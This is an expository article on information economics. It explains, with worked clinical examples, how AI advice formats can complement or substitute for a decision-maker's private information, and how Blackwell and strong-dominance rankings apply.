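# AI advice formats as complements or substitutes for a decision-maker's private information

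## Signals, private information and the value of advice

An AI system that has analysed a patient's records can give the result to a clinician in several forms, called advice formats. It can recommend whether to treat, report a probability of disease, list evidence that the clinician may not have seen, or warn that clinicians often misdiagnose patients of this type. The clinician has also examined the patient and has her own evidence, some of which is not in the records. Which format would help her most?

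Testing each advice format by itself and choosing the one that supports the best decisions can lead to the wrong choice, because the clinician will combine the advice with her own examination. A format that does very well alone may mostly repeat what the examination has already shown her. The same problem arises for a judge who receives a risk score after hearing the defendant.

Statisticians and economists have studied this kind of comparison since the mid-twentieth century, mostly without AI in mind. Recent work on human-AI decisions uses their definitions.

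### States, signals and beliefs

The *state* is the unknown fact on which the right decision depends, here whether the patient has the disease. A *decision problem* consists of the possible states, the actions open to the decision-maker, and a payoff for each pairing of an action with a state. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The payoff is −50 for carrying it on a dry day, −100 for going without it on a wet day, and 0 otherwise. Carrying the umbrella therefore has the higher expected payoff when the chance of rain exceeds one in three. Treatment decisions have the same structure, with treating a patient who doesn't have the disease corresponding to carrying the umbrella on a dry day.

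A *signal* is anything a person can observe whose probability depends on the state or on other observations, such as a cough, a laboratory value or an AI verdict. *Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) describes a signal by its correlation with the state and with other signals, and the correlation with other signals matters a good deal for advice. An advice format, F, is a signal because the probability of each message differs between patients with and without the disease. The clinician's *private information*, H, is also a signal and includes all the evidence she has apart from the AI's advice.

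A clinician's *prior* is the probability she gives to a disease before she observes a signal, and her *posterior* is the probability she gives it afterwards. She can use Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior from the prior and the signal. In an example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), one patient in 1,000 has a disease. The clinician's examination raises suspicion in 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who do not, and the AI flags patients at the same two rates. Out of 100,000 patients, 100 have the disease. The examination raises suspicion in 70 of them and in 999 of the 99,900 healthy patients, so the probability of disease after an examination that raises suspicion is 70 out of 1,069, or about 6.5%.

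What an AI flag adds depends on how it is related to the examination result. Amin and colleagues assume the two signals are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the state is known, neither signal helps predict the other. The AI flags 70% of patients with the disease and 1% of healthy patients, whether or not the examination was suspicious. Across all patients the two signals still tend to agree, because both track the disease. The 100,000 patients then divide as follows.

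| Examination | AI | With disease | Healthy | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| suspicious | flag | 49 | 10 | 83.1% |
| suspicious | no flag | 21 | 989 | 2.1% |
| clear | flag | 21 | 989 | 2.1% |
| clear | no flag | 9 | 97,912 | under 0.01% |

When the clinician already suspects a patient, the AI's flag raises the probability from 6.5% to 83.1%. Suppose instead that the AI had worked from her own notes and flagged exactly the patients she already suspected. It would still flag 70% of patients with the condition and 1% of those without it, but its flag would leave the probability at 6.5%.

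### Standalone value and marginal value

The value of advice depends on payoffs as well as probabilities. Suppose the payoff is 1 for treating a patient with the disease, −0.05 for treating a healthy patient, and 0 for leaving anyone untreated. Treatment is then worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds 1/21, about 4.8%. Without any signal, the clinician should treat nobody.

The *standalone value* of a format, v(F), is the gain in expected payoff from using F alone and optimally, compared with the best decision on the prior. With u(a, s) for the payoff of action a in state s, and E for an average over what is still uncertain,

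v(F) = E[ max over a of E[u(a, s) | F] ] − max over a of E[u(a, s)].

The first term is the average payoff, over all possible messages, to someone who reads the message and picks the best action for it. For the AI flag, this means treating every flagged patient. The gain per 100,000 patients is 70 − 0.05 × 999 = 20.05. The examination has the same error rates, so v(H) is also 20.05.

Now let the clinician have both signals, with joint value v(F,H). With conditionally independent signals, the table shows that she should treat only the patients whom both signals pick out, for a gain of 49 minus 0.5, or 48.5. The *marginal value* of the format is what it adds for someone who already has H:

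v(F|H) = v(F,H) − v(H).

The marginal value of the AI's advice here is 48.5 − 20.05 = 28.45. With the examination alone, the clinician treats all 1,069 suspicious cases. With the AI's advice as well, she treats only 59 of them, which leaves 21 patients with the disease untreated but spares 989 healthy ones. For the AI that copies her notes, the joint value is just v(H), so the marginal value is zero. Testing each AI alone would not reveal this difference.

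This is why Amin and colleagues warn against judging an assistant by its benchmark results. A better benchmark score is evidence of a higher v(F), but v(F|H) may hardly change if the improvement lies in evidence the clinician already has.

All these quantities depend on the payoffs in the decision problem as well as on the signal. When the task is to estimate a number under squared-error loss, v(F) is the average reduction in variance from observing F. Under logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises confident but wrong forecasts, v(F) is the mutual information between F and the state.

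For someone who uses signals optimally, none of these values can be negative. A decision-maker who sees both F and H can ignore F and use any rule based on H alone. The best rule based on both signals therefore does at least as well as the best rule based on H alone, so v(F,H) ≥ v(H). Whitmeyer and Williams (2024), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, make the same point by describing information as a good with free disposal.

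In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) prove the same fact from the shape of the payoff. The expected payoff of each action, plotted against the probability of disease, is a straight line. If a decision-maker always takes the best action, her expected payoff follows the upper edge of these lines, which is a convex curve (it never bends downwards). A new signal can raise or lower her belief, but the average of her possible new beliefs equals her original belief. Because the curve is convex, her average payoff across the new beliefs is at least her payoff at the original one. The gain is zero when the new beliefs all fall on one straight stretch of the curve, so that no message would change her action.

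The guarantee holds only when the person uses the advice optimally. Amin and colleagues show that a person who treats overlapping evidence as independent, an error known as correlation neglect, can make worse decisions with informative advice than without it.

### Complements and substitutes

Two signals, F and H, are *complements* when each is worth more if the other is available, so that v(F|H) > v(F), and *substitutes* when each is worth less, so that v(F|H) < v(F). *All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) uses the same definition for a fixed decision and a fixed prior. In the running example, the AI with independent evidence is a complement to the examination, because it is worth 28.45 with the examination and 20.05 without it. The AI that copies the notes is a substitute, because it is worth 0 with the examination and 20.05 without it.

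Chen and Waggoner illustrate the extreme cases with someone who receives a payoff of 1 for correctly guessing a fair coin toss. If two signals both reveal the toss, they are substitutes, each worth 0.5 alone and nothing once the other is known. If the person must instead guess whether two fair tosses differ, and each signal reveals one of them, the signals are complements, worthless alone but worth 0.5 together. In their everyday example of predicting rain, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, since each is probably worth less after the other. Temperature and dew point (the temperature at which the air's moisture begins to condense) tend to be complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together and neither figure alone shows whether they are.

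Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of v(F|H) to v(F) can take any value from zero upwards. In their rare-disease example, the ratio is very large if the treatment is so hazardous that a 6.5% probability of disease could not justify it. Neither the examination nor the AI flag then changes any decision alone, so each has a standalone value of zero, but together they can justify treatment.

The definition mentions only what H does for F, but the relation runs equally in both directions. Substituting the definition of marginal value gives

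v(F|H) − v(F) = v(F,H) − v(H) − v(F),

v(H|F) − v(H) = v(F,H) − v(F) − v(H).

The right-hand sides are the same, so

v(F|H) − v(F) = v(H|F) − v(H).

The examination changes the value of the advice by the same amount as the advice changes the value of the examination, so the advice cannot be a complement to the examination while the examination is a substitute for the advice. A hospital could also ask which advice format makes its clinicians' own examinations most valuable.

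If I(F,H) stands for this shared difference, the interaction between the two signals, then v(F|H) = v(F) + I(F,H). For two formats F₁ and F₂ offered to the same clinician,

v(F₁|H) − v(F₂|H) = [v(F₁) − v(F₂)] + [I(F₁,H) − I(F₂,H)].

A standalone test makes the comparison in the first bracket. The second bracket depends on how each format fits with what the clinician already knows. If it has the opposite sign and is large enough, the ranking reverses. The sign of an interaction usually depends on the decision, though some pairs of signals are complements in every decision and others are substitutes in every decision.

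### Blackwell dominance and its assumption

A signal's value changes with the payoffs, but the statistician David Blackwell supplied the standard way to rank signals without depending on them. One signal *Blackwell dominates* another if it is at least as valuable in every decision problem when each is used alone. Checking every decision problem is impossible, but dominance is equivalent to a condition on the signals themselves.

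The condition is that the weaker signal is a *garbling* of the stronger, meaning that someone could produce it from the stronger one by adding noise or dropping detail, without looking at the state. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives a numerical example that can be adapted to advice formats. Suppose an AI score is low, middle or high with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for healthy patients, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for patients with the disease. A
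 verdict based on this score reports "healthy" for low, "diseased" for high, and the result of a coin toss for middle. The verdict is right 75% of the time in either state (0.6 plus half of 0.3). If half the patients have the disease, a high score puts the probability of disease at about 86%, while a verdict of "diseased" puts it at only 75%. Nobody can recover the score from the verdict, because no processing of the verdict alone can produce a belief as strong as 86%.

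Blackwell's theorem is that F₁ is at least as valuable as F₂ for every prior and every decision problem, when each is used alone, exactly when F₂ is a garbling of F₁. If F₂ is a garbling of F₁, someone who sees the score can generate the verdict from it and follow any rule designed for the verdict, so the score can never be worth less. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the harder converse for two possible states and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein proved it for signals with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

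Many pairs of signals have no Blackwell ranking. For example, one test might catch half of all cases and never raise a false alarm, while another catches every case but also flags half of healthy patients. Only a positive result on the first test can make a clinician certain that the disease is present, and only a negative result on the second can make her certain that it is absent. Neither test is a garbling of the other, so the better choice depends on the decision.

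Even where the ranking exists, it assumes that each source is the agent's only source of information, as Whitmeyer and Williams point out. Advice to an informed person rarely meets this assumption. The garbling condition uses only the probabilities of each signal's messages in each state, not how those messages relate to anything else the user has seen. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) notes that an analysis of complements and substitutes may need the joint distribution of the two signals. In the running example, both AIs flag 70% of patients with the disease and 1% of the rest, so they are equally good by Blackwell's standard, but one is worth 28.45 to the clinician who has examined her patients and the other is worth nothing.

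Blackwell showed in 1951 that if one signal is sufficient for another (his term for the garbling relation), it remains so when a third signal is added to both, provided the third is independent of each of them given the state. So if the examination is conditionally independent of both formats, the Blackwell-dominant format is still at least as valuable to the clinician who has examined the patient. This ranking can fail only if her evidence is related to the advice in a way that the state does not explain, for instance because both draw on the same scan. A ranking that holds in only one decision problem can change even when her evidence is conditionally independent of the advice.

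## How a less informative format can become the more valuable one

A hospital might have to choose between an AI verdict and a warning about the type of case. The warning carries no information about the disease, so it would rank below the verdict if each were tested on its own. But it can be worth three times as much as the verdict to a clinician who has already examined the patient.

### The atypical-case example

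Half of the patients have the disease, and the clinician must decide which ones. Her payoff is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for an incorrect one, so her expected payoff equals her accuracy.

Her private information, H, is a positive or negative examination finding. The finding is right 90% of the time in ordinary cases, which make up 70% of patients. The other 30% are atypical cases with misleading symptoms, and the finding is right in only 20% of them. Overall, it is right for 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% of patients. She cannot tell the two types of case apart. Atypical cases are equally common among patients with and without the disease, and within each type the finding is equally accurate for both groups.

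Format A is an AI verdict of "disease" or "no disease". It is right for 75% of patients with the disease and 75% of those without it, and its errors are unrelated to the type of case and to the errors in the finding. Format C only flags the atypical cases.

Someone who has only the verdict should follow it, and will be right 75% of the time. With only the flag, they would do no better than guessing, at 50%, because a flagged patient is as likely to have the disease as any other.

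Now give the verdict to the clinician who has her finding. Out of 10,000 patients, the two sources are right and wrong as follows.

| | Finding right | Finding wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict right | 5,175 | 2,325 | 7,500 |
| Verdict wrong | 1,725 | 775 | 2,500 |
| Total | 6,900 | 3,100 | 10,000 |

When the sources agree, she should accept their shared answer. They disagree on 4,050 patients, and the verdict is right for 2,325 of those, so she should side with the verdict there too, which means following it for every patient. Her accuracy is then 75%, and her own examination no longer affects any diagnosis.

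If she gets the flag instead, she keeps her finding in the 7,000 ordinary cases and is right 6,300 times. In the 3,000 flagged cases, her finding is wrong 2,400 times, so she does the opposite of what it suggests and is right those 2,400 times. In total, she diagnoses 8,700 patients correctly, or 87%.

| Format | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the finding | Marginal value given the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
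| None | 50% | 69% | – |
| A: verdict | 75% | 75% | 0.06 |
| C: atypical-case flag | 50% | 87% | 0.18 |

The verdict has a value of 0.25 alone but only 0.06 when the decision-maker already has the finding, so it is a substitute for the finding, with an interaction of −0.19. The flag is a complement, with an interaction of +0.18, because its value rises from 0 alone to 0.18 with the finding. The 0.37 gap between these interactions exceeds the verdict's standalone lead of 0.25, so the flag becomes the more valuable format when the decision-maker has the finding.

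The flag would still help the clinician more if a developer raised the verdict's accuracy from 75% to 85%, a large gain on a benchmark. When two independent yes-or-no signals disagree and the disease is as likely as not, the more accurate signal is the better guide, so her accuracy with a verdict is the higher of the verdict's accuracy and her own 69%. The verdict would have to be right more than 87% of the time to help her more than the flag does.

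The result can hold even when few cases are atypical. If only 5% of patients were atypical, her finding would be right 86.5% of the time. The verdict would not improve her accuracy, but the flag would raise it to 89.5%.

The example requires the finding to be worse than chance in atypical cases, so that the flag reverses its meaning. If the finding were right half the time in those cases, she would have no better guess to replace it with, and the flag would not improve her accuracy. In the example as given, she gains even if she is unwilling to act against her own finding. If she tossed a coin for each flagged patient, she would be right in 6,300 + 1,500 = 7,800 cases, which is still more than with the verdict.

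At the extreme, the finding could always be right in ordinary cases and always wrong in atypical ones. It would then be right for 70% of patients, and combining it with the flag would reveal the truth in every case. *Selling supplemental information* (2025) studies such signals, which fully reveal the state when combined with a signal a person already has. There may be no single least informative signal that does this, because many pairs of signals can't be compared under Blackwell's ranking.

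### Why the ranking reverses

By Blackwell's standard, the verdict is at least as good as the flag in every decision, because the flag is a garbling of the verdict. The flag appears for 30% of patients with the disease and 30% of those without it, so someone who has the verdict could match those probabilities by ignoring it and tossing a weighted coin that comes up "atypical" 30% of the time.

The AI flags cases in which the clinician's finding tends to be wrong. Flagged cases make up 30% of patients but contain 2,400 of her 3,100 errors, or 77%. A coin toss that flagged 30% of patients would mark about 30% of her errors and 30% of her correct findings, so she would have no reason to reverse any of them. Her accuracy would stay at 69% with the coin toss but reaches 87% with the AI's flag, although both have the same probability of flagging a patient in each state.

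The phrase "better informed" can mislead here because it has two meanings, which Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2022) separate in *Information Hierarchies*. One person may have more accurate information about the state than another, or may know everything the other knows and possibly more. Someone with the verdict has more accurate information than someone with the flag, but doesn't know everything that person knows, because the verdict doesn't indicate whether the case is atypical.

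### Rankings that survive private information

Blackwell's 1951 result for formats that are conditionally independent of the clinician's evidence has a short proof. Suppose F₂ is a garbling of F₁. Then there is a rule g(f₂|f₁), the probability of reporting f₂ after seeing f₁, such that in every state s

P(f₂|s) = Σ over f₁ of g(f₂|f₁) P(f₁|s).

Multiply both sides by P(h|s), the probability of the clinician's finding in that state. Because each format is conditionally independent of H, these products are joint probabilities, so

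P(f₂,h|s) = Σ over f₁ of g(f₂|f₁) P(f₁,h|s).

Someone with F₁ and H can therefore imitate the pair (F₂,H) by leaving the finding unchanged and applying g to the advice. This makes (F₂,H) a garbling of (F₁,H), so v(F₁,H) ≥ v(F₂,H) in every decision problem. Subtracting v(H) from both sides gives v(F₁|H) ≥ v(F₂|H).

If the advice is conditionally independent of the clinician's examination finding, the finding changes her prior but not how she should interpret the advice. Blackwell's ranking holds for every prior, including the one she has after the examination, so the more informative format remains at least as valuable.

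The condition has to hold for both formats. In the atypical-case example, only the verdict satisfies it. The ranking can also fail when only the stronger format is related to H. In the rare-disease example, one AI copied the clinician's notes and so flagged 70% of patients with the disease and 1% of the rest. A weaker AI with independent evidence flags 60% and 1%. Without the clinician's information, the weaker AI's flag is a garbling of the copying AI's flag, and its value is 10.05 per 100,000 patients against 20.05. Given the examination, the copying AI adds nothing and the weaker one adds 21.45.

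No independence assumption is needed when one format is computed from the other. For example, software might give a positive verdict whenever its probability of disease exceeds a fixed threshold. A clinician who knows the threshold and sees the probability can work out the verdict herself, so she can follow any plan she would have followed with the verdict, whatever else she knows. If she uses advice optimally, the verdict can never be more valuable to her than the probability. The same holds for a colour band computed from a percentage, or a count of the items in an itemised list of evidence.

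If the software also adds random noise, this guarantee holds only if the noise is unrelated to the clinician's evidence. A coin toss inside the software will normally meet that requirement. The atypical-case flag does not, since it looks like pure noise to someone who has only the verdict but becomes informative when combined with the finding.

In *Information Hierarchies*, Brooks and colleagues call one signal statistically redundant given another if adding it would leave a person's beliefs about the state unchanged. Before the finding arrives, the flag is redundant in this sense for someone who has the verdict. It will stay redundant, whatever else the person learns, only if the verdict determines whether the flag appears. Otherwise, they note, some further information would make the flag informative.

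### Testing the ranking for one known clinician

When H is known, Blackwell's theorem gives a complete test for comparing the two formats. The clinician with F₁ has the pair (H, F₁), which can be treated as a single signal, and likewise for F₂. F₁ is therefore at least as valuable to her as F₂ in every decision problem exactly when (H, F₁) Blackwell dominates (H, F₂).

The atypical-case flag passes this test when compared with the verdict. With two states, the easiest way to see this is to compare the beliefs that each pair can produce. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) uses an equivalent form of Blackwell's condition, in which the better signal spreads beliefs further apart without changing their average.

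If the clinician uses the flag to correct her finding and then forgets which type of case it was, her probability of disease is either 87% or 13%, because the corrected finding is right 87% of the time. With the verdict instead of the flag, her probability is 86.97% when both the verdict and her finding indicate disease and 13.03% when neither does. When they disagree, it is about 57% or 43%, depending on which one indicates disease. These four probabilities all lie between 13% and 87%, and they have the same average of 50%. She could therefore reproduce all the information in the verdict and finding together by adding suitable noise to the corrected finding.

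For this clinician, the flag is at least as valuable as the verdict in every decision, whatever the payoffs. Her private information reverses the Blackwell ranking, since without the finding the verdict is at least as valuable as the flag in every decision.

If the verdict were more accurate, right 85% of the time, neither format would be better for every decision. The flag would still give higher accuracy, 87% against 85%. But a positive finding and a verdict that agreed with it would raise the probability of disease to about 93%, while the finding and flag can never raise it above 90%. She would therefore do better with the verdict when deciding on a hazardous treatment that is justified only above 92%.

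Results of this kind apply only to the private information for which they were derived. In *Comparison of Oracles*, Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025) study public announcements to several people with fixed private information, and they must analyse each configuration of that information separately. In one example, two rock bands each choose whether to perform today or tomorrow, and a storm will arrive on one of those days. There are four equally likely situations, two for each day. One forecaster always knows the day of the storm. The other knows it in two of the situations but cannot tell the remaining two apart, although the storm comes on a different day in each.

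A listener with no other information would predict the day of the storm correctly every time with the first forecaster and 75% of the time with the second. But each band can already tell apart the two situations that the second forecaster confuses, so once that forecaster reports everything it knows, both bands know the day, just as they would with the first. The first forecaster's large standalone advantage therefore doesn't help them.

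### A ranking that holds for every clinician

Clinicians notice different things, and a hospital rarely knows what each has noticed, so it may want to know when one format is at least as valuable as another for every decision and every H. Brooks and colleagues prove in *Comparisons of Signals* that this holds exactly when each message of the better format either reveals the state or refines a message of the other format. They call this condition *reveal-or-refine*, and Whitmeyer and Williams call the ranking *strong dominance*.

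The theorem represents signals in a way that records how they relate to one another. Alongside the state, it uses a number x, drawn at random between 0 and 1, to stand for everything else that affects what people observe. A signal is a partition of all the combinations of state and x into cells, one for each message. Observing the signal means learning which cell contains the true combination. The probability of a message in a given state is the length of the range of x that its cell covers in that state.

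In the atypical-case example, x can be laid out in the same way for patients with and without the disease.

| Range of x | Type of case | Finding | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.63 | ordinary | right | no |
| 0.63 to 0.70 | ordinary | wrong | no |
| 0.70 to 0.76 | atypical | right | yes |
| 0.76 to 1 | atypical | wrong | yes |

The overlaps between two signals' partitions show what the signals reveal together. A positive finding with a flag covers a length of 0.06 for patients with the disease, where the finding is right, and 0.24 for healthy patients, where it is wrong. The probability of disease is therefore 0.06 / 0.30 = 20%. A weighted coin would also cover a total length of 0.30 in each state, but it would take 30% of every row rather than all of the last two rows. The garbling condition depends only on total lengths, while the value of advice to an informed person also depends on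 where the cells lie.

A message *reveals the state* if it can occur in only one state. It *refines* a message of the other format if its cell lies entirely inside that message's cell, so anyone who sees it knows what the other format would have shown. Some messages of the better format can meet the condition by revealing the state and others by refining. For example, a new report might give the old risk score for most patients but replace it with "biopsy confirms disease" where a conclusive result exists. A clinician who reads the biopsy result cannot recover the old score, but she doesn't need it because she already knows the patient has the disease.

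One direction of the proof shows that if F₁ reveals-or-refines F₂, the clinician does at least as well with F₁ as with F₂, whatever the decision and whatever her private information. If the message from F₁ reveals the state, she can choose the best action for that state, and no other advice could improve on it. If the message refines one from F₂, she knows what F₂ would have shown and can do whatever she would have done with F₂ and her own evidence.

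For the other direction, suppose the condition fails. Then F₁ has a message, a, that can occur in at least two states and alongside at least two messages of F₂. So there are two states, s and s′, and two messages of F₂, b and b′, such that a can occur with b in state s and with b′ in state s′.

F₂ becomes the better choice when the decision-maker has private information H of the following kind. There is a group of cases in which F₁ always shows a. In half of them the state is s and F₂ shows b, and in the other half the state is s′ and F₂ shows b′. H reveals the state in every case outside this group, but for cases inside it, H reveals only that they belong to the group.

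A clinician with this H needs advice only inside the group. There, F₂ identifies the state, because b means s and b′ means s′. F₁ shows a in both halves of the group, so she still finds the two states equally likely. If she is paid for naming the state correctly, she does better with F₂, because she is always right with it and sometimes wrong with F₁. A format that fails the condition therefore cannot be the better one for every H.

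This H is contrived, but more natural examples exist. Whitmeyer and Williams discuss two conditionally independent tests, one right three-quarters of the time and the other two-thirds. The first test Blackwell-dominates the second but does not strongly dominate it, because the first test's result does not determine the second's. Suppose a clinician has used the weaker test for years and can tell exactly when it is wrong. If the two states are equally likely, she can reach 100% accuracy with the weaker test by reversing its mistaken results, but only 75% with the stronger one.

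A Blackwell ranking of two formats still holds when the advice and the clinician's evidence are independent given the state. But if the two formats are independent of each other given the state, no ranking holds for every H, because the clinician cannot infer from the better format what the weaker one would have shown her. The exceptions are when the better format reveals the state or when the state alone determines the weaker format's message.

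The requirement is much the same for a narrower kind of decision, in which higher states call for higher actions. Economists often use a weaker ranking, due to Lehmann, for these decisions. Brooks and colleagues show that if this ranking must also hold whatever other signals a person has, the condition is again reveal-or-refine.

### Adding a format and replacing one

Adding a format always satisfies the condition. If a hospital shows the atypical-case flag beside the verdict, clinicians still see the verdict, so no clinician who uses advice optimally can be worse off, whatever she knows and whatever she has to decide. In the example, the two formats together give 87% accuracy with the finding and 75% without it, matching the better format in each situation.

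The verdict and the flag together can also be more useful than either one alone. Suppose again that the finding is right half the time in atypical cases, and so 78% of the time overall. The verdict alone would not improve on that, because it is less accurate than the finding. The flag alone would not improve on it either. With both, the clinician can use her finding in ordinary cases and the verdict in flagged ones, which raises her accuracy to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 85.5%.

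Replacing one format with another can leave clinicians worse off unless they can still work out the old message or the new one reveals the state. Clinicians who get a probability instead of the thresholded verdict based on it don't face this risk, but replacing an old model with a more accurate one usually does carry it. For example, clinicians may have learned that the old score runs too low for patients with kidney disease, and they can't use that knowledge once the score is gone. Showing both scores would let them keep using it but would make the report longer.

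In principle, designers can turn any Blackwell improvement into a safe one. Green and Stokey proved in 1978 that if one signal Blackwell dominates another, some version of the better signal, with the same probabilities in each state, contains the weaker one. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, construct such a version by subdividing each cell of the existing signal until the result is as informative as the new signal.

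With a larger collection of formats, it is not always possible to let every reader of a better format know everything in the weaker ones. Suppose a hospital wants a full report, two partial reports and a brief alert, where the full report dominates both partial reports and each of those dominates the alert. Brooks and colleagues give a set of signals with this ranking for which no such design exists. In their example, the alert sometimes leaves its reader with a one-in-six probability of one state. If the full report contains one of the partial reports, its reader can never be certain of that state in those cases, but if it contains the other, its reader must sometimes be certain of it, so it cannot contain both. They prove that a design exists for every set of signals with a given ranking if the diagram of that ranking has no loops. With three or more states, any loop makes some sets impossible.

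A hospital could also offer several formats and let each clinician pick one after she knows what she has to decide. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) studies this arrangement. In one example, there are three possible states and two sources. One source reveals whether the state is the first, and the other reveals whether it is the third. A third source gives the result of one of these two, chosen at random, and shows which one was chosen. Having a choice between the first two sources is at least as useful as the random one for every decision, because the person can take whichever suits her problem, though neither source alone is at least as useful for every decision.

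Wang proves that having a choice of sources beats having a single rival source in every decision exactly when some lottery over those sources Blackwell dominates the rival, provided the lottery's outcome is disclosed. Correlation between the sources doesn't matter because the decision-maker never combines them, but their correlation with her private information, H, does. If H is known, one can apply the theorem after joining H to every source.

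### Advice that arrives over time

Advice often comes in stages, such as at triage and again after the laboratory results. Clinicians also act in stages, and may have to choose whether to treat now or wait. The 2026 version of *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals* extends reveal-or-refine to this setting. Whitmeyer and Williams describe advice over time as a sequence of signals, each including everything seen earlier. The decision-maker's private information can also grow over time.

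They prove that one sequence is at least as valuable as another, for every such decision and all private information, exactly when the first reveals-or-refines the second at every date. If this condition holds, a person with the first sequence can act as she would have with the second until she learns the state, then choose the best remaining actions. If it fails at some date, then by the single-date theorem, some private information makes the second sequence more valuable for a decision in which only that date's action matters.

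The ranking also holds at any date partway through. Given what the clinician has seen of the better sequence and what she has learned for herself, she can expect to do at least as well by continuing with that sequence as with the other.

For a person with no other information, rankings over time are much harder to characterise and can be surprising. Whitmeyer and Williams adapt an example from Greenshtein (1996) in which a decision-maker prefers to see the weaker of two tests first. The tests, described above, are right three-quarters and two-thirds of the time. The state is either L or R, and R has a prior probability of 80%. Choosing L pays 1 if the state is L and 0.9 if it is R. Choosing R pays 1 if the state is R and nothing if it is L. R is therefore the better choice only when its probability is at least 10/11, or about 91%.

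R is likely enough to choose only if both tests favour it. Its probability is then 96%, compared with less than 86% for any other combination of results. The decision-maker sees one test immediately and can wait for the other at a small cost. If the first result favours L, she should choose L immediately, since the second could not change her mind. If it favours R, waiting is worthwhile.

Her final choice is the same whichever test comes first, but the order affects how often she pays to wait. The stronger test favours R with probability 0.65 and the weaker test with probability 0.60, so she waits less often and does better on average if she sees the weaker test first.

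A weaker test cannot be the more valuable one if the stronger test strongly dominates it. Someone who saw the stronger test first would know either what the weaker one would have shown or the state itself, so she could copy any decision to act or wait that she would have based on the weaker test. Whitmeyer and Williams show that seeing one test first and both later is better than seeing the other first and both later, in every decision and with any private information, exactly when the first test strongly dominates the other.

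The timing of an AI advice format can therefore matter as much as its final content. Suppose one system gives a verdict at triage and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing at triage but later provides a full probability, from which clinicians can work out the same verdict. The second system refines the first by the end of the day but not at triage, so a clinician who must act at triage may do better with the first. A system that gave the verdict at triage and the probability later would refine the first system at both times.

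## Signals that are complements or substitutes in every decision

The flag for atypical cases has no value on its own in any decision about the disease, so a clinician's own finding can only raise its value. Few kinds of advice have the same relation to her finding in every decision. The same AI verdict may complement her finding when she is considering a dangerous treatment and substitute for it when the treatment is harmless. In *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013) ask which pairs of signals are complements in every decision and which are substitutes in every decision.

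### Turning the definition into a Blackwell comparison

Börgers and colleagues call F and H complements if v(F|H) ≥ v(F) for every prior and every set of payoffs, and substitutes if v(F|H) ≤ v(F) for all of them. The definition allows ties because in some decisions no signal would change the choice. Since v(F|H) = v(F,H) − v(H), the condition for complements is

v(F,H) ≥ v(F) + v(H).

Nobody could check this for every decision one at a time, but halving both sides turns each into the value of a lottery. Each lottery can be described as an information service that tosses a fair coin and tells the user how it landed. The "both or neither" service provides F and H on heads and nothing on tails, so it is worth ½v(F,H). The "one or the other" service provides F on heads and H on tails, so it is worth ½v(F) + ½v(H).

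F and H are therefore complements in every decision exactly when "both or neither" Blackwell dominates "one or the other", and substitutes in every decision exactly when the dominance is reversed. We can test either condition with a single garbling check instead of checking every decision.

This check can be done with any single prior that gives every state positive probability. The comparison already covers all payoffs, and Chopra (2025) proves in *A Note on Complementary and Choice of Information* that changing the prior has the same effect as rescaling the payoffs in each state.

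### Complements and the reversal of meaning

With two states and two possible results for each signal, two informative signals are complements in every decision only if they show *meaning reversal*. This happens when two results that favour the same state when seen separately favour the other state when seen together.

Suppose a patient has either condition A or condition B, with equal probability. The AI measures one blood marker and the clinician measures another. Condition A usually raises exactly one of the markers, while condition B more often raises both or neither.

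| AI's marker | Clinician's marker | Patients with A | Patients with B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| high | normal | 40% | 20% | 66.7% |
| normal | high | 40% | 20% | 66.7% |
| normal | normal | 0% | 30% | 0% |

Each marker is high in 60% of patients with A and 50% of those with B, so one high marker raises the probability of A to 54.5%. A second high marker lowers it to 40%. A clinician with only one of the markers would be right 55% of the time. With both, she would be right 70% of the time by diagnosing A when exactly one is high and B otherwise. The AI's marker therefore improves her accuracy by 5 percentage points if she has no marker of her own and by 15 if she does.

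A little algebra shows why the reversal matters. Let D_F be the difference between A and B in how often the AI's marker is high, and D_H the same difference for the clinician's marker. Let d be the difference in how often both are high. In the table, D_F and D_H are 0.1 and d is −0.1. When the payoff is accuracy and the conditions are equally likely, the markers are worth ½D_F and ½D_H alone. The value of the pair is a quarter of the sum of the differences in the four rows, ignoring their signs:

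v(F,H) = ¼ ( |d| + |D_F − d| + |D_H − d| + |D_F + D_H − d| ).

If d is negative, two high markers favour B, and the formula gives ½D_F + ½D_H + |d|. The pair is then worth more than the two markers separately by |d|, the size of the reversal. If d is between 0 and D_F + D_H, two high markers favour A and two normal ones favour B, so nothing reverses. The pair is then worth less than ½D_F + ½D_H, so the markers are substitutes in this decision. If d is greater than D_F + D_H, two normal markers favour A, which is also a reversal.

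A reversal is enough to make the markers complements in every other decision too. If a treatment for A is worthwhile only when A is more likely than B, only patients with exactly one high marker can qualify. The AI's marker is high in some of these patients, and the clinician's is high in the rest. Someone who sees only one marker would also have to treat the patients with two high markers, who probably have B, but someone who sees both can exclude them. A similar but longer argument covers treatments for B.

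### Why substitutes are rare

Two signals that are substitutes in every decision must meet a stricter condition. After one signal produces the result that gives the strongest evidence for a state, the other signal must add nothing.

Suppose that no single result can raise the probability of disease above 80%, but some combination raises it to 85%. Only the combination can then justify a treatment that is worthwhile only above 82%, so the signals are complements for that decision, as they are for the hazardous treatment in the rare-disease example. Shah and colleagues prove that, in general, one signal can reduce another's value only if it could change the choice by itself.

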